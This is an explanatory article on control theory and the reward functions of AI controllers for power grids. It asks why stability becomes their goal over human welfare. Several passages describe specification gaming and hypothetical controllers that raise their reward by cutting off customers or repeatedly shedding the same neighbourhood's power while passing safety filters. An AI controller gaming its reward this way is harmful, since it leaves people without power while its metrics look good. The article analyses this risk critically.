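# Stability and human welfare as goals of AI systems that control infrastructure

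## What does it mean for a controller to regulate toward something?

A controller is anything that measures a system, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies controllers, and cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, studies control and communication in both machines and living things. Controllers regulate the frequency of power grids, the pressure in water mains and the stock in warehouses. An AI system that runs a grid or a supply chain is also a controller. People want such systems to serve their welfare, meaning how well their lives go, including health, safety and access to basic services. No sensor measures welfare directly, so a controller regulates a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place.

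### The feedback loop

A household thermostat system has all the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the householder picks a target, or setpoint, say 20 °C. The error is the setpoint minus the measurement. The thermostat uses the error to drive an actuator, the part that acts on the world, in this case a heater. A disturbance is anything that the controller doesn't control that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as an open window or a cold night. The heater changes the temperature, which changes the sensor's measurement and therefore the error. Engineers call this feedback.

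*State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) defines the state of a system as the information someone would need now, along with the future inputs, to predict what the system will do next. A room's state includes the heat stored in the walls as well as the air temperature. The thermostat measures only the air temperature, so the temperature of the walls is a hidden variable.

Most industrial controllers turn error into action by some version of one rule. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, 97% of which used it. Without an optional third term that anticipates future error, it reads

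u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt

Here u is the signal to the actuator, e is the error, and kp and ki are constants, called gains, that the engineer chooses. The first (proportional) term responds to the current error. The second (integral) term responds to the error accumulated so far.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that every ten minutes a room cools by a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures and warms by one degree for each kilowatt of heating. When it is 10 °C outdoors, 1 kW keeps the room at 20 °C. Then the outdoor temperature drops to 0 °C. The controller takes a reading every ten minutes, and both of its gains are 0.5. In place of the integral, it uses a running sum of errors, which is at 2 from past operation.

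| Reading | Room (°C) | Error e | Running sum of errors | Heater u (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 19.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 19.10 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 19.59 | 0.41 | 4.31 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 19.99 | 0.01 | 4.32 | 2.16 |

At reading 0 the error is zero, so the heater stays at 1 kW. It replaces only one of the two degrees the room loses, and the temperature falls to 19 °C. The controller then raises the heat. After reading 4 the room overshoots by about 0.16 degrees, then settles at 20 °C with the heater at 2 kW. The proportional term alone would not have brought the room back to 20 °C. If the heater starts at 1 kW and adds half a kilowatt per degree of error, the room settles at 18.3 °C, where the remaining error of 1.7 degrees produces just enough extra heat to hold the temperature steady.

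Åström and Murray give a short proof that the integral term removes the standing error. Suppose the signal u and the error e both settle to constant values. If the constant error were not zero, its integral would grow without end and u would keep changing, which contradicts the assumption. So the error must be zero. The proof needs no model of the room and holds even if the room behaves nonlinearly. It does require that a steady state exists, and a weak actuator can prevent one. If the heater in the example could give only 1.5 kW, the room would cool to 15 °C and stay there while the running sum climbed. When the weather turned mild, the heater would keep running at full power until the sum had come down again, an effect engineers call windup.

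The guarantee is also limited to the *sensor reading*, which integral action brings to the setpoint. If the sensor reads two degrees high, the same rule will hold the room at 18 °C indefinitely, with a recorded error of zero.

### How a power grid holds 50 or 60 hertz

All the large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the frequency of the supply, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, is a measure of their speed. When customers draw more power than the generators receive from steam or water, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training document from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a utility's storage tanks, which drops when the pumps don't keep up with customers' use. Frequency is a convenient controlled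 variable because a measurement at any wall socket shows whether supply and demand balance across a grid that can span half a continent.

The loop has the same parts as the thermostat's, but more actuators. On each generator, a governor measures the local frequency and admits more steam or water when it falls. A typical disturbance is the sudden loss of a power station, which happens daily, according to NERC. The governors halt the fall within seconds, but because they use proportional feedback, the frequency settles below nominal, like the heater that stuck at 18.3 °C. A slower controller, automatic generation control, then brings the frequency back to nominal over the following minutes, as the integral term did for the room's temperature.

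This slower controller reduces a calculated number called the area control error. Each regional operator in a large grid computes its own by comparing the power flowing across its borders with the power it has contracted to buy or sell, then correcting for frequency. In an example from NERC, an operator has agreed to import 300 megawatts and is importing 310, so it is 10 short. The frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz, and the operator's share of the correction is to cut output by 5 megawatts. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts, so the operator should raise generation by 5 although the frequency is already too high. Even at this level, then, the controlled variable is something people constructed to share obligations fairly among neighbouring operators.

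People also choose the setpoint. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recording of a generation outage in Europe on 8 December 2004 and notes that the setpoint was 49.99 hertz rather than the nominal 50. Many clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the supply, and the operators were correcting the drift those clocks had accumulated. North American practice has been similar. If a grid runs at 60.002 hertz for ten hours, such clocks end up 1.2 seconds fast, and operators could lower the setpoint to 59.98 hertz until the error shrank. Operators make these adjustments to keep the clocks accurate, not because the generators require them.

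A second way to restore frequency is to reduce demand. If the frequency falls to a preset value, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers so that the rest of the grid keeps running. Engineers call this load shedding, and NERC describes it as a safety net for severe disturbances. A megawatt of extra generation and a megawatt of disconnected homes have the same effect on the frequency reading.

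### Layers, each with a setpoint from above

Governors and generation control are the two fastest layers of decision-making in a power grid. The slowest layer takes years, as companies and regulators decide which power stations and lines to build. *Towards a Sustainable Power Grid* (2021) describes the next few layers. The system operator chooses which generating units will run a day ahead, then revises that choice over windows of three or four hours. About an hour ahead, it sets each unit's output and the capacity to keep in reserve. All of these calculations use point forecasts, which give a single predicted value for each uncertain quantity. The operator then repeats the last step, economic dispatch, every five to ten minutes. As *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* (2021) explains, generation control receives the resulting setpoints, adjusts them and sends them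 to the controllers at the power stations. Its designers made it slow so that it does not interfere with the governors.

Chemical plants have the same arrangement. Skogestad (1999), in *Plantwide control*, lists five layers: scheduling (weeks), site-wide optimisation (a day), local optimisation (an hour), supervisory control (minutes) and regulatory control (seconds). Controlled variables are defined as the variables that link two layers, with the upper layer computing the setpoint and the lower layer implementing it. The upper layer can be a computer or an engineer who changes a few numbers once a day.

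Layering makes large systems manageable because each controller can treat everything slower than itself as fixed and everything faster as already done. But each layer passes a setpoint to the one below as a number, without the reasons for it, and this matters for welfare. The governor at a power station receives a target in megawatts that would be the same whether the electricity were going to a hospital or an empty warehouse. Even the dispatch layer has little more information. According to *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (2022), it minimises the cost of balancing generation and load within the limits of the equipment, and its inputs are generators' price offers and outputs, unit limits, line flows, reserve requirements and a load forecast. The load forecast is the only input that reflects the people who use the electricity.

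### Controllers that plan and controllers that learn

None of the controllers so far is an AI system. Each follows a rule or performs a calculation that an engineer wrote out in full. Two other methods matter for the AI controllers in later sections. In both, the designer specifies an objective, as a cost or reward, and the actions are worked out from it.

In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the system at each reading to predict what various sequences of actions would do over the next N steps, and picks the sequence that minimizes an objective function. A common choice is Σ[(y − r)² + λu²], which penalizes the distance between the predicted measurement y and the setpoint r, and penalizes control effort u with weight λ. The controller carries out only the first action of the plan, then takes a new measurement and plans again. Skogestad wrote that the method had spread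 widely in industry by 1999, and it is good at keeping a plant right up against its limits. But Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, disputes that it can solve every control problem and defends combinations of simple loops that need much less knowledge of the plant.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a written plan. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator at first, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for turning measurements into actions, to raise the expected total reward E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where γ is a factor just below one that makes later rewards count for less. For a thermostat, a designer might set the reward at −(20 − T)², where T is the measured temperature. No one would have written a heating rule, and the resulting behaviour could not be predicted with certainty from the reward.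 Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended result, such as a student copying homework to get marks.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

When someone says that a controller's goal is to keep a grid stable, "goal" can mean the objective, the controlled variable, or the purpose. The objective is the cost or reward function that somebody wrote down. The controlled variable is the quantity that the controller's behaviour actually holds steady. The purpose is what people hoped to get by building the controller.

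AI safety researchers make nearly the same distinctions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates the task that a designer wants done, the proxy objective that the designer specifies, and what the system does. DeepMind calls these the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour, according to Analytics India Magazine. An observer can test a controller's behaviour, at least in principle, by checking which variable holds steady despite disturbances.

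A thermostat in the hallway of a house illustrates the distinction between objective, controlled variable and purpose. Its objective is to keep the error small, its controlled variable is the air temperature within a few centimetres of the sensor, and its purpose is to keep the people in the house warm and well. If somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, the sensor still reads 20 °C and the error is still zero, but the bedrooms may be at 14 °C. The controller has worked as designed, and an engineer who looked only at its records would find no fault.

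Sometimes a controller has no written objective. Watt's governor, the pair of spinning weights that kept early steam engines at a constant speed, had a controlled variable and a purpose but no cost function. Chemical plants do have an explicit cost, usually in money, but their controllers regulate temperatures, pressures and compositions. Skogestad remarks that there is no explicit requirement to control many of these variables. Plant engineers choose them because they expect that holding them steady will tend to keep the cost low, though they may be wrong about how the plant behaves.

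"Stable" is a similarly loose term. In the usual engineering sense, given in FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a loop is stable if bounded disturbances lead to bounded errors. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, insisted that stability belongs to some aspect of a thing and never to the thing as a whole. His example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a square card balanced on one edge, which is stable when pushed along that edge but falls over when pushed at right angles to it. By the same reasoning, "the grid is stable" is incomplete unless the speaker adds which variable is stable and against what kind of disturbance.

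### Essential variables and Wiener's warning

Ashby also had a way to state at least one kind of purpose, survival, in measurable terms. Each species has certain variables, which Ashby called essential variables, that must stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has no further effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Essential variables are tightly linked, so a large change in one sooner or later changes the others. An experimenter can find them without any theory by starting animals from many different conditions and watching which deviations fade and which keep growing. Ashby could then define survival as behaviour that "takes no essential variable outside given limits".

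Two parts of this definition apply to infrastructure. The first is that essential variables need limits, whereas most controllers have setpoints, and the variables can move a great deal within those limits without harm. The second is the tie between survival and stability. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats them as one concept, so an animal survives an operation if its condition afterwards still counts as living. A controller that stabilises the essential variables of the people who depend on it is therefore doing what they need. Frequency is roughly an essential variable of a grid, since generators and motors fail outside its limits, but no grid controller measures body temperature, which is an essential variable of a person.

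In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who named cybernetics, warned that designers may give a machine the wrong purpose. Some machines act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot intervene before the action is complete. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine should first be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people truly want and not merely a "colorful imitation of it". In one example, a bottle factory runs on a program of maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

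Wiener also made a point about measurement that is quoted less often. Correcting a machine is itself a feedback action, so the person at the switch needs to know when to turn the machine off as well as have the power to do it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but no longer send back signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. The bottle factory's owner had a working switch but no timely report on sales. An operator who supervises a grid through its frequency meter could similarly lack timely information about the households on the grid.

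Wiener was mostly thinking about machines that learn, but the problem arises wherever a fast controller serves a slow and poorly measured purpose. Even the simple loops in this section have it in a mild form. When do the objective, the controlled variable and the purpose diverge in AI systems that run infrastructure, and whom does that hurt?

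## What are AI controllers of infrastructure rewarded for today?

The AI systems closest to live power grids mostly advise people. Controllers that learn to act on their own run mainly in simulators, and researchers publish the reward functions used to train them. These functions make explicit what the designers want the controllers to do. Most of them reward keeping the grid running and keeping losses or costs low. They usually represent demand as a number of megawatts, and none of the functions below has a term that depends on which customers lose service.

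### From advice to direct control

In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's transmission grid, announced a pilot of generative AI for managing outages. The software processes reports of generators and lines that are out of service for maintenance, but does not set any generator's output. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has trialled a tool that proposes ways to reroute power a day ahead. In 2019 the Jiangsu branch of China's State Grid installed a learned controller in its control centre. It suggests voltage and power-flow adjustments every five minutes.

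Some US government laboratories have worked on more direct control. Sandia National Laboratories tested a voltage controller with real inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Such a test can show that equipment responds properly to commands, but no customer's power supply depends on the result. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained an emergency controller that decides where and how much load to shed when voltage stays low after a fault. Its results come from simulations. The reward subtracts points for low voltage, load shed and invalid commands, so it penalizes cutting people off, but only by the number of megawatts shed.

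None of these is a learned controller that runs a live transmission grid without human approval. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) attributes the limited use of such controllers to strict safety requirements, brittleness under rare disturbances and poor performance on unfamiliar grids.

### Surviving until the end of the episode

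Much of the research on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Learning to Run a Power Network, a contest series that ran from 2019 to 2023, also used it. An agent receives a simulated grid and a recording of demand in five-minute steps. It can switch lines on and off, rearrange connections inside substations or change generators' output. On the smallest grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines, an episode lasts up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. The simulator disconnects a line if it stays above its limit for three steps in a row or ever exceeds twice its limit. Neighbouring lines then carry its power and may overload too, and the cascade typically ends in a blackout.

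Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, write out the contest's scoring formula. For each step that the grid survives, the cost is

price × (network losses + redispatch + change in curtailed renewables) × 1/12 hour

Network losses are the power produced minus the power consumed, and redispatch is the total change made to generators' planned output. After a blackout, every remaining step is charged for the entire demand at the most expensive generator's rate. The scorer then converts the total cost into points: 100 for an idealised operation with minimal losses, 80 for a reference run that finishes safely, 0 for doing nothing, and −100 for an immediate blackout.

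This score does depend on how long an outage lasts, but the simulator never restores power, so every blackout lasts for the rest of the four weeks. Suppose demand is a steady 250 megawatts and the top price is $40 per megawatt-hour. A blackout that starts with one day left adds 250 × 24 × 40 = $240,000 to the cost, and one that starts with two days left adds twice that. The $40 is what it would have cost to generate the electricity. A household or a hospital might pay far more than that to avoid losing power.

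The contest score is for finished agents. During training, designers can use any reward they think will produce a good agent. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid. The simplest gives 1 point for each step in which the grid is operating, and 0 if the episode has ended or the agent tries an illegal action. Another is exp(−u − 0.5n), where u grows with the load on the most heavily used lines and n is the number of disconnected lines. A third rewards low losses, and a fourth adds up four goals with different weights.

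Agents trained on the simplest reward, which was for survival, did best, lasting 7,937 of the 8,064 steps on average (98.43%). Those trained on the exponential reward lasted 7,485 steps, the loss-based reward 6,705 and the weighted sum 4,484, while an agent that did nothing lasted 847. Zetto and colleagues think the more elaborate rewards distracted the agents with conflicting subgoals. Their agent also searches through possible sequences of actions and picks the one that survives longest, which probably favours a survival reward. Because the experiment measured success by survival, it could not show whether any of the six rewards was better for customers.

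Zetto and colleagues also varied what the agents could observe. Agents that saw only how heavily each line was loaded learned faster and more consistently than agents that also saw demand, generation and voltage. Peak survival was about the same, at 7,340 steps with line loads alone and 7,287 with full information. They therefore recommend showing agents only line loads. This is sensible for an agent whose only goal is survival, but it means the agent can't directly observe customers' demand.

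### Rewards for efficiency

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, use a different reward in three of the contests. Two of these share a grid with 36 substations, and the third has a grid with 118. At each step the agent receives

load ÷ production

and if the grid fails it receives a penalty instead. When generators produce 1,020 megawatts to serve 1,000, the reward is 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is power lost in the network. If demand exceeds production, the episode ends. Their best agents reached survival rates of 92.9%, 84.8% and 54.3% in the three contests, against 78.3%, 72.9% and 33.7% for a comparison method based on an earlier contest winner.

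A ratio of this kind doesn't account for how much electricity people wanted. If a controller cut off half the customers and met the remaining 500 megawatts of demand with 505 megawatts of production, the reward would rise to 0.99. The agents in these experiments can't do that, because they can only switch lines and rearrange substations, but the formula would be unsafe for a controller that could cut off customers.

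*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) combines many terms in one reward. The agent operates a simplified simulator modelled on Grid2Op and gains 1 point per step. It loses 0.5 for each line that trips, 0.05 for each overloaded line and 0.01 for each line above 80% of its limit. It loses smaller amounts for using the battery and for mismatches between supply and demand, and it loses 50 points if an episode fails.

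The sizes of the penalties reflect the designers' priorities. When a battery's charge is below 40% or above 60%, the penalty is ten times the square of its distance from that range, measured as a fraction of capacity. The penalty for a battery at 20% is therefore 0.4 points per step, almost as much as for losing a line. This keeps energy in reserve. The failure penalty equals the reward for 50 steps, or about four hours of operation, and an early failure also forfeits the points for the remaining steps. A full battery also ends the episode, even though it doesn't necessarily leave anyone without power.

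### Safety as a separate cost

Combining operating cost and safety violations into one reward lets an agent accept a violation in exchange for cheaper operation. Some newer benchmarks separate the two with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each measure of safety violations below a limit. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers five tasks of this type.

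In Pan and colleagues' distribution task, an agent manages six flexible loads on a local network for 24 hours, choosing every half hour what fraction of each load to curtail or postpone. The reward is the negative of network losses, and the safety cost counts violations of voltage limits. Losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, so cutting the current by 10% cuts the losses by 19%. The agent can therefore raise its reward by supplying less electricity, and the paper's summary of the task lists no penalty for the electricity that customers go without. The voltage limits may not discourage this either, since removing load tends to raise voltage where it is too low.

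In the transmission task, a single operator runs 54 generators, and its reward is the negative of operating cost. The reward leaves out overloaded lines and shortfalls in reserve capacity, which the task measures separately. Pan and colleagues first trained an agent on the reward alone. It ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first, but it broke line limits in 36% of evaluations and reserve requirements in 7%.

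They then used a Lagrangian method, which in effect trains the agent on

reward − λ₁ × overloads − λ₂ × reserve shortfalls

and raises each λ while the corresponding violations remain too high. The second agent had no reserve shortfalls and overloaded lines in only 6% of evaluations, at a cost of £3.50 million a day. When the researchers cut line capacities to 85%, overloads rose to 16% for this agent and to 49% for the cheaper one. So the agent did protect what its designers counted as safety, at least most of the time, once training put a price on it.

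In two of the other tasks, the reward depends heavily on whose controller it is. In the market task, five generating companies learn to bid, and each is rewarded for its own profit. Together they made £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when they bid at cost, and electricity buyers would pay the difference. In the data-centre task, unfinished work counts as a safety cost, but that work is computing jobs.

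*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) does penalize cutting customers off. The benchmark has nine industrial planning problems, including one in which agents order stock for a supply chain. In the grid-storage problem, an agent sets the output of three generators, charges and discharges batteries, and can deliberately shed load, while one line is out of service because of wildfire risk. The reward is the negative of the total cost of fuel, emergency balancing generation and load shedding. Shedding load adds to that total but doesn't end the episode, which always runs for 24 hours.

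An agent that minimises cost will shed load whenever serving it would cost more than the penalty for unserved energy. If the penalty per megawatt-hour is the same everywhere, the agent also has no reason to share out the cuts. Cutting one megawatt from one neighbourhood for ten hours incurs the same penalty as cutting one megawatt from each of ten neighbourhoods for an hour, although ten hours without heating on a winter night is far more dangerous than one.

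| Reward | What raises it | What ends the episode | Does it matter who loses service? | Does it matter for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest score, as given by Li and colleagues | Lower losses, less redispatch, no blackout | Blackout, or four weeks | No | Yes, as total demand until the scenario ends |
| Survival reward tested by Zetto and colleagues | Each step of operation | Blackout, or four weeks | No | Only as missed points |
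| Load ÷ production, Wan and colleagues | Lower losses | Grid failure, or three to seven days | No | Only as missed points |
| Combined reward, Hu and colleagues | Operation, balanced supply, lightly loaded lines | Network splits, imbalance, full or empty battery, or about ten days | No | Only as missed points |
| Distribution task, Pan and colleagues | Lower losses | 24 hours | No | No term in the reward |
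| Grid storage, Ramanujam and colleagues | Lower fuel, balancing and load-shedding costs | 24 hours | No term for individual customers | Yes, shedding costs money in every hour |

The omission in the "who" column is less serious for the contests when the only bad outcome is a blackout of the whole grid, because everyone loses service together and an agent that prevents blackouts serves them all. The omission matters once a controller can cut off some customers to protect the rest. This is possible in the tasks with flexible loads and load shedding, and it is the only function of the Pacific Northwest emergency controller.

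### When AI writes the reward

Language models now also help design rewards. In the training method of Wan and colleagues, a language model reviews past episodes and adjusts the reward for up to four important decisions by fixed amounts. It works from a summary that lists the action, the reward, the most heavily used line and the number of overloads at each key moment. The summary includes no information about the people on the grid. The trained controller runs without the language model, which was too slow to control the grid. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took 3,415 seconds on a test that the trained controller finished in 39 seconds.

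Li and colleagues went further in September 2026 and had an AI agent write whole reward functions in code. For each candidate, a separate program trains a new grid controller from scratch and scores it with the contest formula. Before writing the next batch, the agent can read the full record of earlier attempts, including failures, and its own notes on what went wrong. The agent had 128 attempts, as did five other automated methods that used the same language model.

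On the 14-substation grid, the best reward the search found led to a contest score 192.8% above the average of the other methods. The resulting controller completed more of the sixteen four-week test scenarios than any other. One competing method completed a few and the remaining four completed none, so the percentage is a comparison with weak methods. The researchers also reported the result on the same sixteen scenarios that the search used to select the best reward. This tends to inflate the score, though the other methods had the same advantage.

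The AI could change the reward used in training, but its instructions forbid it to edit the code that calculates the contest score, and warn against candidates whose reward rises while the score does not. This is a sensible guard against specification gaming, because a training reward that diverges from the contest score gets rejected, but it offers no protection if the score itself diverges from what people need. The agent's written task is to keep every load supplied, but the score is calculated from losses, generator adjustments and total demand after a blackout. A better search would find rewards that raise this score further, but nothing in the score would favour adding a term for vulnerable customers.

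Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. The agent sees only text, so it cannot detect some failures, such as a robot that scores well by moving unnaturally.

### Filters that block unsafe actions

A runtime safety filter checks each action before the controller carries it out. The filter that Malik tested on Grid2Op simulates one step ahead and predicts the load on every line. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the filter blocks the action and the controller does nothing instead. The filter changes which actions reach the grid but not the reward, which still penalises overloads and collapse and favours long episodes.

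With one line forced out of service on the small grid, an ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps. Adding the filter, which blocked about 24 actions per episode, raised this to 158. A version that also limited the agent to a short list of simple actions lasted all 200 steps and needed the filter only once every four episodes. On a larger grid, the ordinary controller lasted all 200 steps without the filter, so that test gives no evidence that the filter prevents failures.

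In the tests with a forced outage, the ordinary controller with the filter still had an average peak line load of 114% of the limit, so the results don't support Malik's description of safety under the filter as guaranteed at every step. The likely reason is that "do nothing" is not always safe. If losing one line has already overloaded another, blocking the controller's action leaves the overload in place. The manuscript is also unfinished, with a drafting note where its figures should be, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

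This kind of filter would not protect customers from unfair power cuts either. It checks line loads, and disconnecting a neighbourhood usually reduces them. If the controller could shed load, it could cut off the same neighbourhood every evening and pass the check each time. To block this, the filter would need a limit on how long any group of customers can go without power, and data on who is currently without it.

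## Why does stability become the goal?

Most of the rewards designed for grid controllers favour stability, the tendency of a system to return to, or stay near, an operating state after a disturbance. Yet few of the designers would say that they care more about line loads than about households. Four explanations are plausible, and all could be true at once, though the evidence for some is much better than for others. First, operators can measure stability every second, but they learn about harm to people late or never. Second, training that ends when the grid collapses teaches a controller to avoid collapse before anything else. Third, engineers can prove that a system is stable, so they ask for stability. Fourth, researchers in cybernetics, which supplied some of the theory, have often defined good regulation as low variation.

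### Fast data on the grid, slow data on people

Control rooms collect readings from across a grid every few seconds, and some newer sensors report dozens of times a second. Information about people's welfare arrives much more slowly. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 for most of a year. In August 2018 the government raised it to 2,975, an estimate of excess deaths by researchers at George Washington University. Long power cuts were one of several causes, and it is hard to tell how many deaths they caused.

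Delay especially affects a controller that learns from rewards, because the discount factor γ gives less weight to later rewards and penalties. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives a day after the action has 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 5.5%, of its original weight. After a month it has practically none. Training on simulated four-week episodes also leaves out any effects that appear after the fourth week.

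Successful regulation also hides the disturbances it counters and the actions taken to counter them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby imagines choosing between two heated water baths after testing each for a day. The better bath has the flatter temperature record, which does not show the draughts and cold objects that disturbed the bath. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like. On a power grid, a steady frequency record does not show whether operators disconnected a suburb to keep it steady.

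Slow measurement is a good explanation for why the rewards omit health, but it does not explain well why they also omit the length of each household's outage. A controller that sheds load selects which circuits to disconnect, so it could count the minutes each one has been off, and in a simulator this would take almost no extra computation. Designers who leave this out have either not thought of it or decided that someone else is responsible for it.

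### Training that ends at a collapse

Suppose a controller earns 1 point for each step that the grid survives, and γ is again 0.99. From a safe state it can expect about 100 points, the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on. If an action earns one extra point now but adds a 2% chance of collapse, the controller loses about 2 expected points from that risk, so training discourages the action regardless of what the extra point rewards.

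Whether the controller learns to keep the grid stable depends on the sign of the reward. If it loses 1 point per step for operating costs, and a collapse ends the episode without further penalty, then running the grid scores about −100 and letting it collapse at once scores 0. Designers who use negative rewards therefore have to add a penalty for collapse.

Researchers outside the contests also end an episode when the grid blacks out. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective as keeping the grid stable and measures performance by "survive time", the number of steps before a blackout. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, combines a survival reward with terms for overloads and cost.

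RL2Grid also uses survival earlier, to decide which actions an agent may take. A single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations, so Marchesini and colleagues ranked switching actions by how long the grid survived under each and gave the agents only the highest-ranked ones. On the 14-substation grid, the easier version allows 50 of 209 actions. An action that helped customers in some other way but did little for survival could be excluded before training began.

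Many agents also do nothing unless stability is at risk. Most of the 26 controllers listed in a survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), stay idle until the most heavily loaded line reaches a threshold, usually 90% of its limit or more. The agent in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) likewise acts only when the grid approaches its limits. The survey mentions a 2024 project with a reward for fairness, but between power plants rather than people.

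This mechanism is real, and it fits Zetto and colleagues' finding that agents rewarded only for survival lasted longest. Whether it harms anyone depends on what counts as a collapse. In Grid2Op, an episode also ends whenever a load goes unserved, because the grid has then failed at its main objective, as *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) explains. An agent that survives there has kept everyone connected. But if someone trains a controller that can shed load, and changes the rule so that shedding no longer ends the episode, the controller can survive by cutting people off.

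### What engineers can prove

Testing a new controller on a live power grid could black out a city, so a mathematical guarantee of stability is very useful. The standard way to get one comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. The method uses a quantity that behaves like energy. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy until it hangs still, where its energy is lowest.

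A Lyapunov function extends this argument to systems that have no obvious energy. The function must be zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else nearby, and it must fall as the system moves. An engineer who finds such a function has shown that the system will return to its operating point after any small enough disturbance.

Suppose a room's heater runs at constant power, and the gap x between the room's temperature and the temperature at which it would settle shrinks by a tenth every ten minutes. Each time, x becomes 0.9x, so V = x² becomes 0.81x², a fall of 19%. V therefore approaches zero, and the room's temperature settles. The proof is the same whether it settles at 20 °C or 12 °C.

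The same is true of a simplified grid. Let ω be the deviation of the frequency from nominal, M the inertia of the spinning generators and D the damping:

M·dω/dt = generation − load − D·ω

When generation equals load, V = ½Mω² changes at a rate of −Dω², which is negative until the frequency returns to nominal. The proof holds whether the operator balanced generation and load by adding power or by disconnecting homes.

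Utilities wanted a steady frequency because equipment fails without one. They had run automatic generation control for decades before *Diagonal Stability of Systems with Rank-1 Interconnections* gave a theoretical analysis of its stability in 2021, so that analysis can't be why they made stability a goal.

Provability probably matters more for learned controllers. Nobody can show that a neural network is safe by inspecting its weights, so operators need another reason to trust it, and they can get proofs only about quantities in their models of the grid. Those models have equations for frequency and line flows but none for a patient whose oxygen machine has stopped. Still, a limit on the length of outages is as easy to specify as stability, and engineers could try to prove that no neighbourhood ever goes more than three hours without power.

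### Regulation as low variation

A well-known theorem in cybernetics defines success without considering whether the outcome is good. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes disturbances D, events S in the system, actions R by the regulator, and outcomes Z that depend on both R and S. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, S is the motion of the bird and gun, R is the events in the hunter's brain, and the good outcomes are those in which the shot hits.

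They list three possible tests of a regulator. Its outcomes might always fall within a set of good ones, they might have a small root-mean-square value on some numerical scale, or they might have low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the result is in bits. Conant and Ashby choose entropy because it works even where an observer can only sort outcomes into classes, such as the species of fish in a trawl. From then on, successful regulation means that H(Z) is as low as possible, and the set of good outcomes plays no part in the proof.

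In any given hour, a town either has power or does not. If it never has power, only one outcome occurs and the entropy is 0. If it has power 90% of the time, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. It is also 0.47 bits if the town has power only 10% of the time. By this criterion, lower entropy means better regulation, so a town that never has power is better regulated than one that has it 90% of the time.

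A town that always had power would also score 0, so the criterion can favour darkness only when perfect service is impossible, as in any shortage. Neither of the other two tests favours the dark town. If full service counts as 1 and none as 0, the root-mean-square shortfall is 1 for the dark town and 0.32 for the town with power 90% of the time. Neither town passes the good-set test.

The theorem proves only that the simplest of the best regulators assigns one action to each state of the system. Suppose that in the same state a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it instead always produced whichever of the two is already more likely overall, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven, which would lower its entropy. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state. It might still choose at random between actions with the same outcome,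 but Conant and Ashby remove this randomness as unnecessary complexity and call the resulting rule from states to actions a model of the system.

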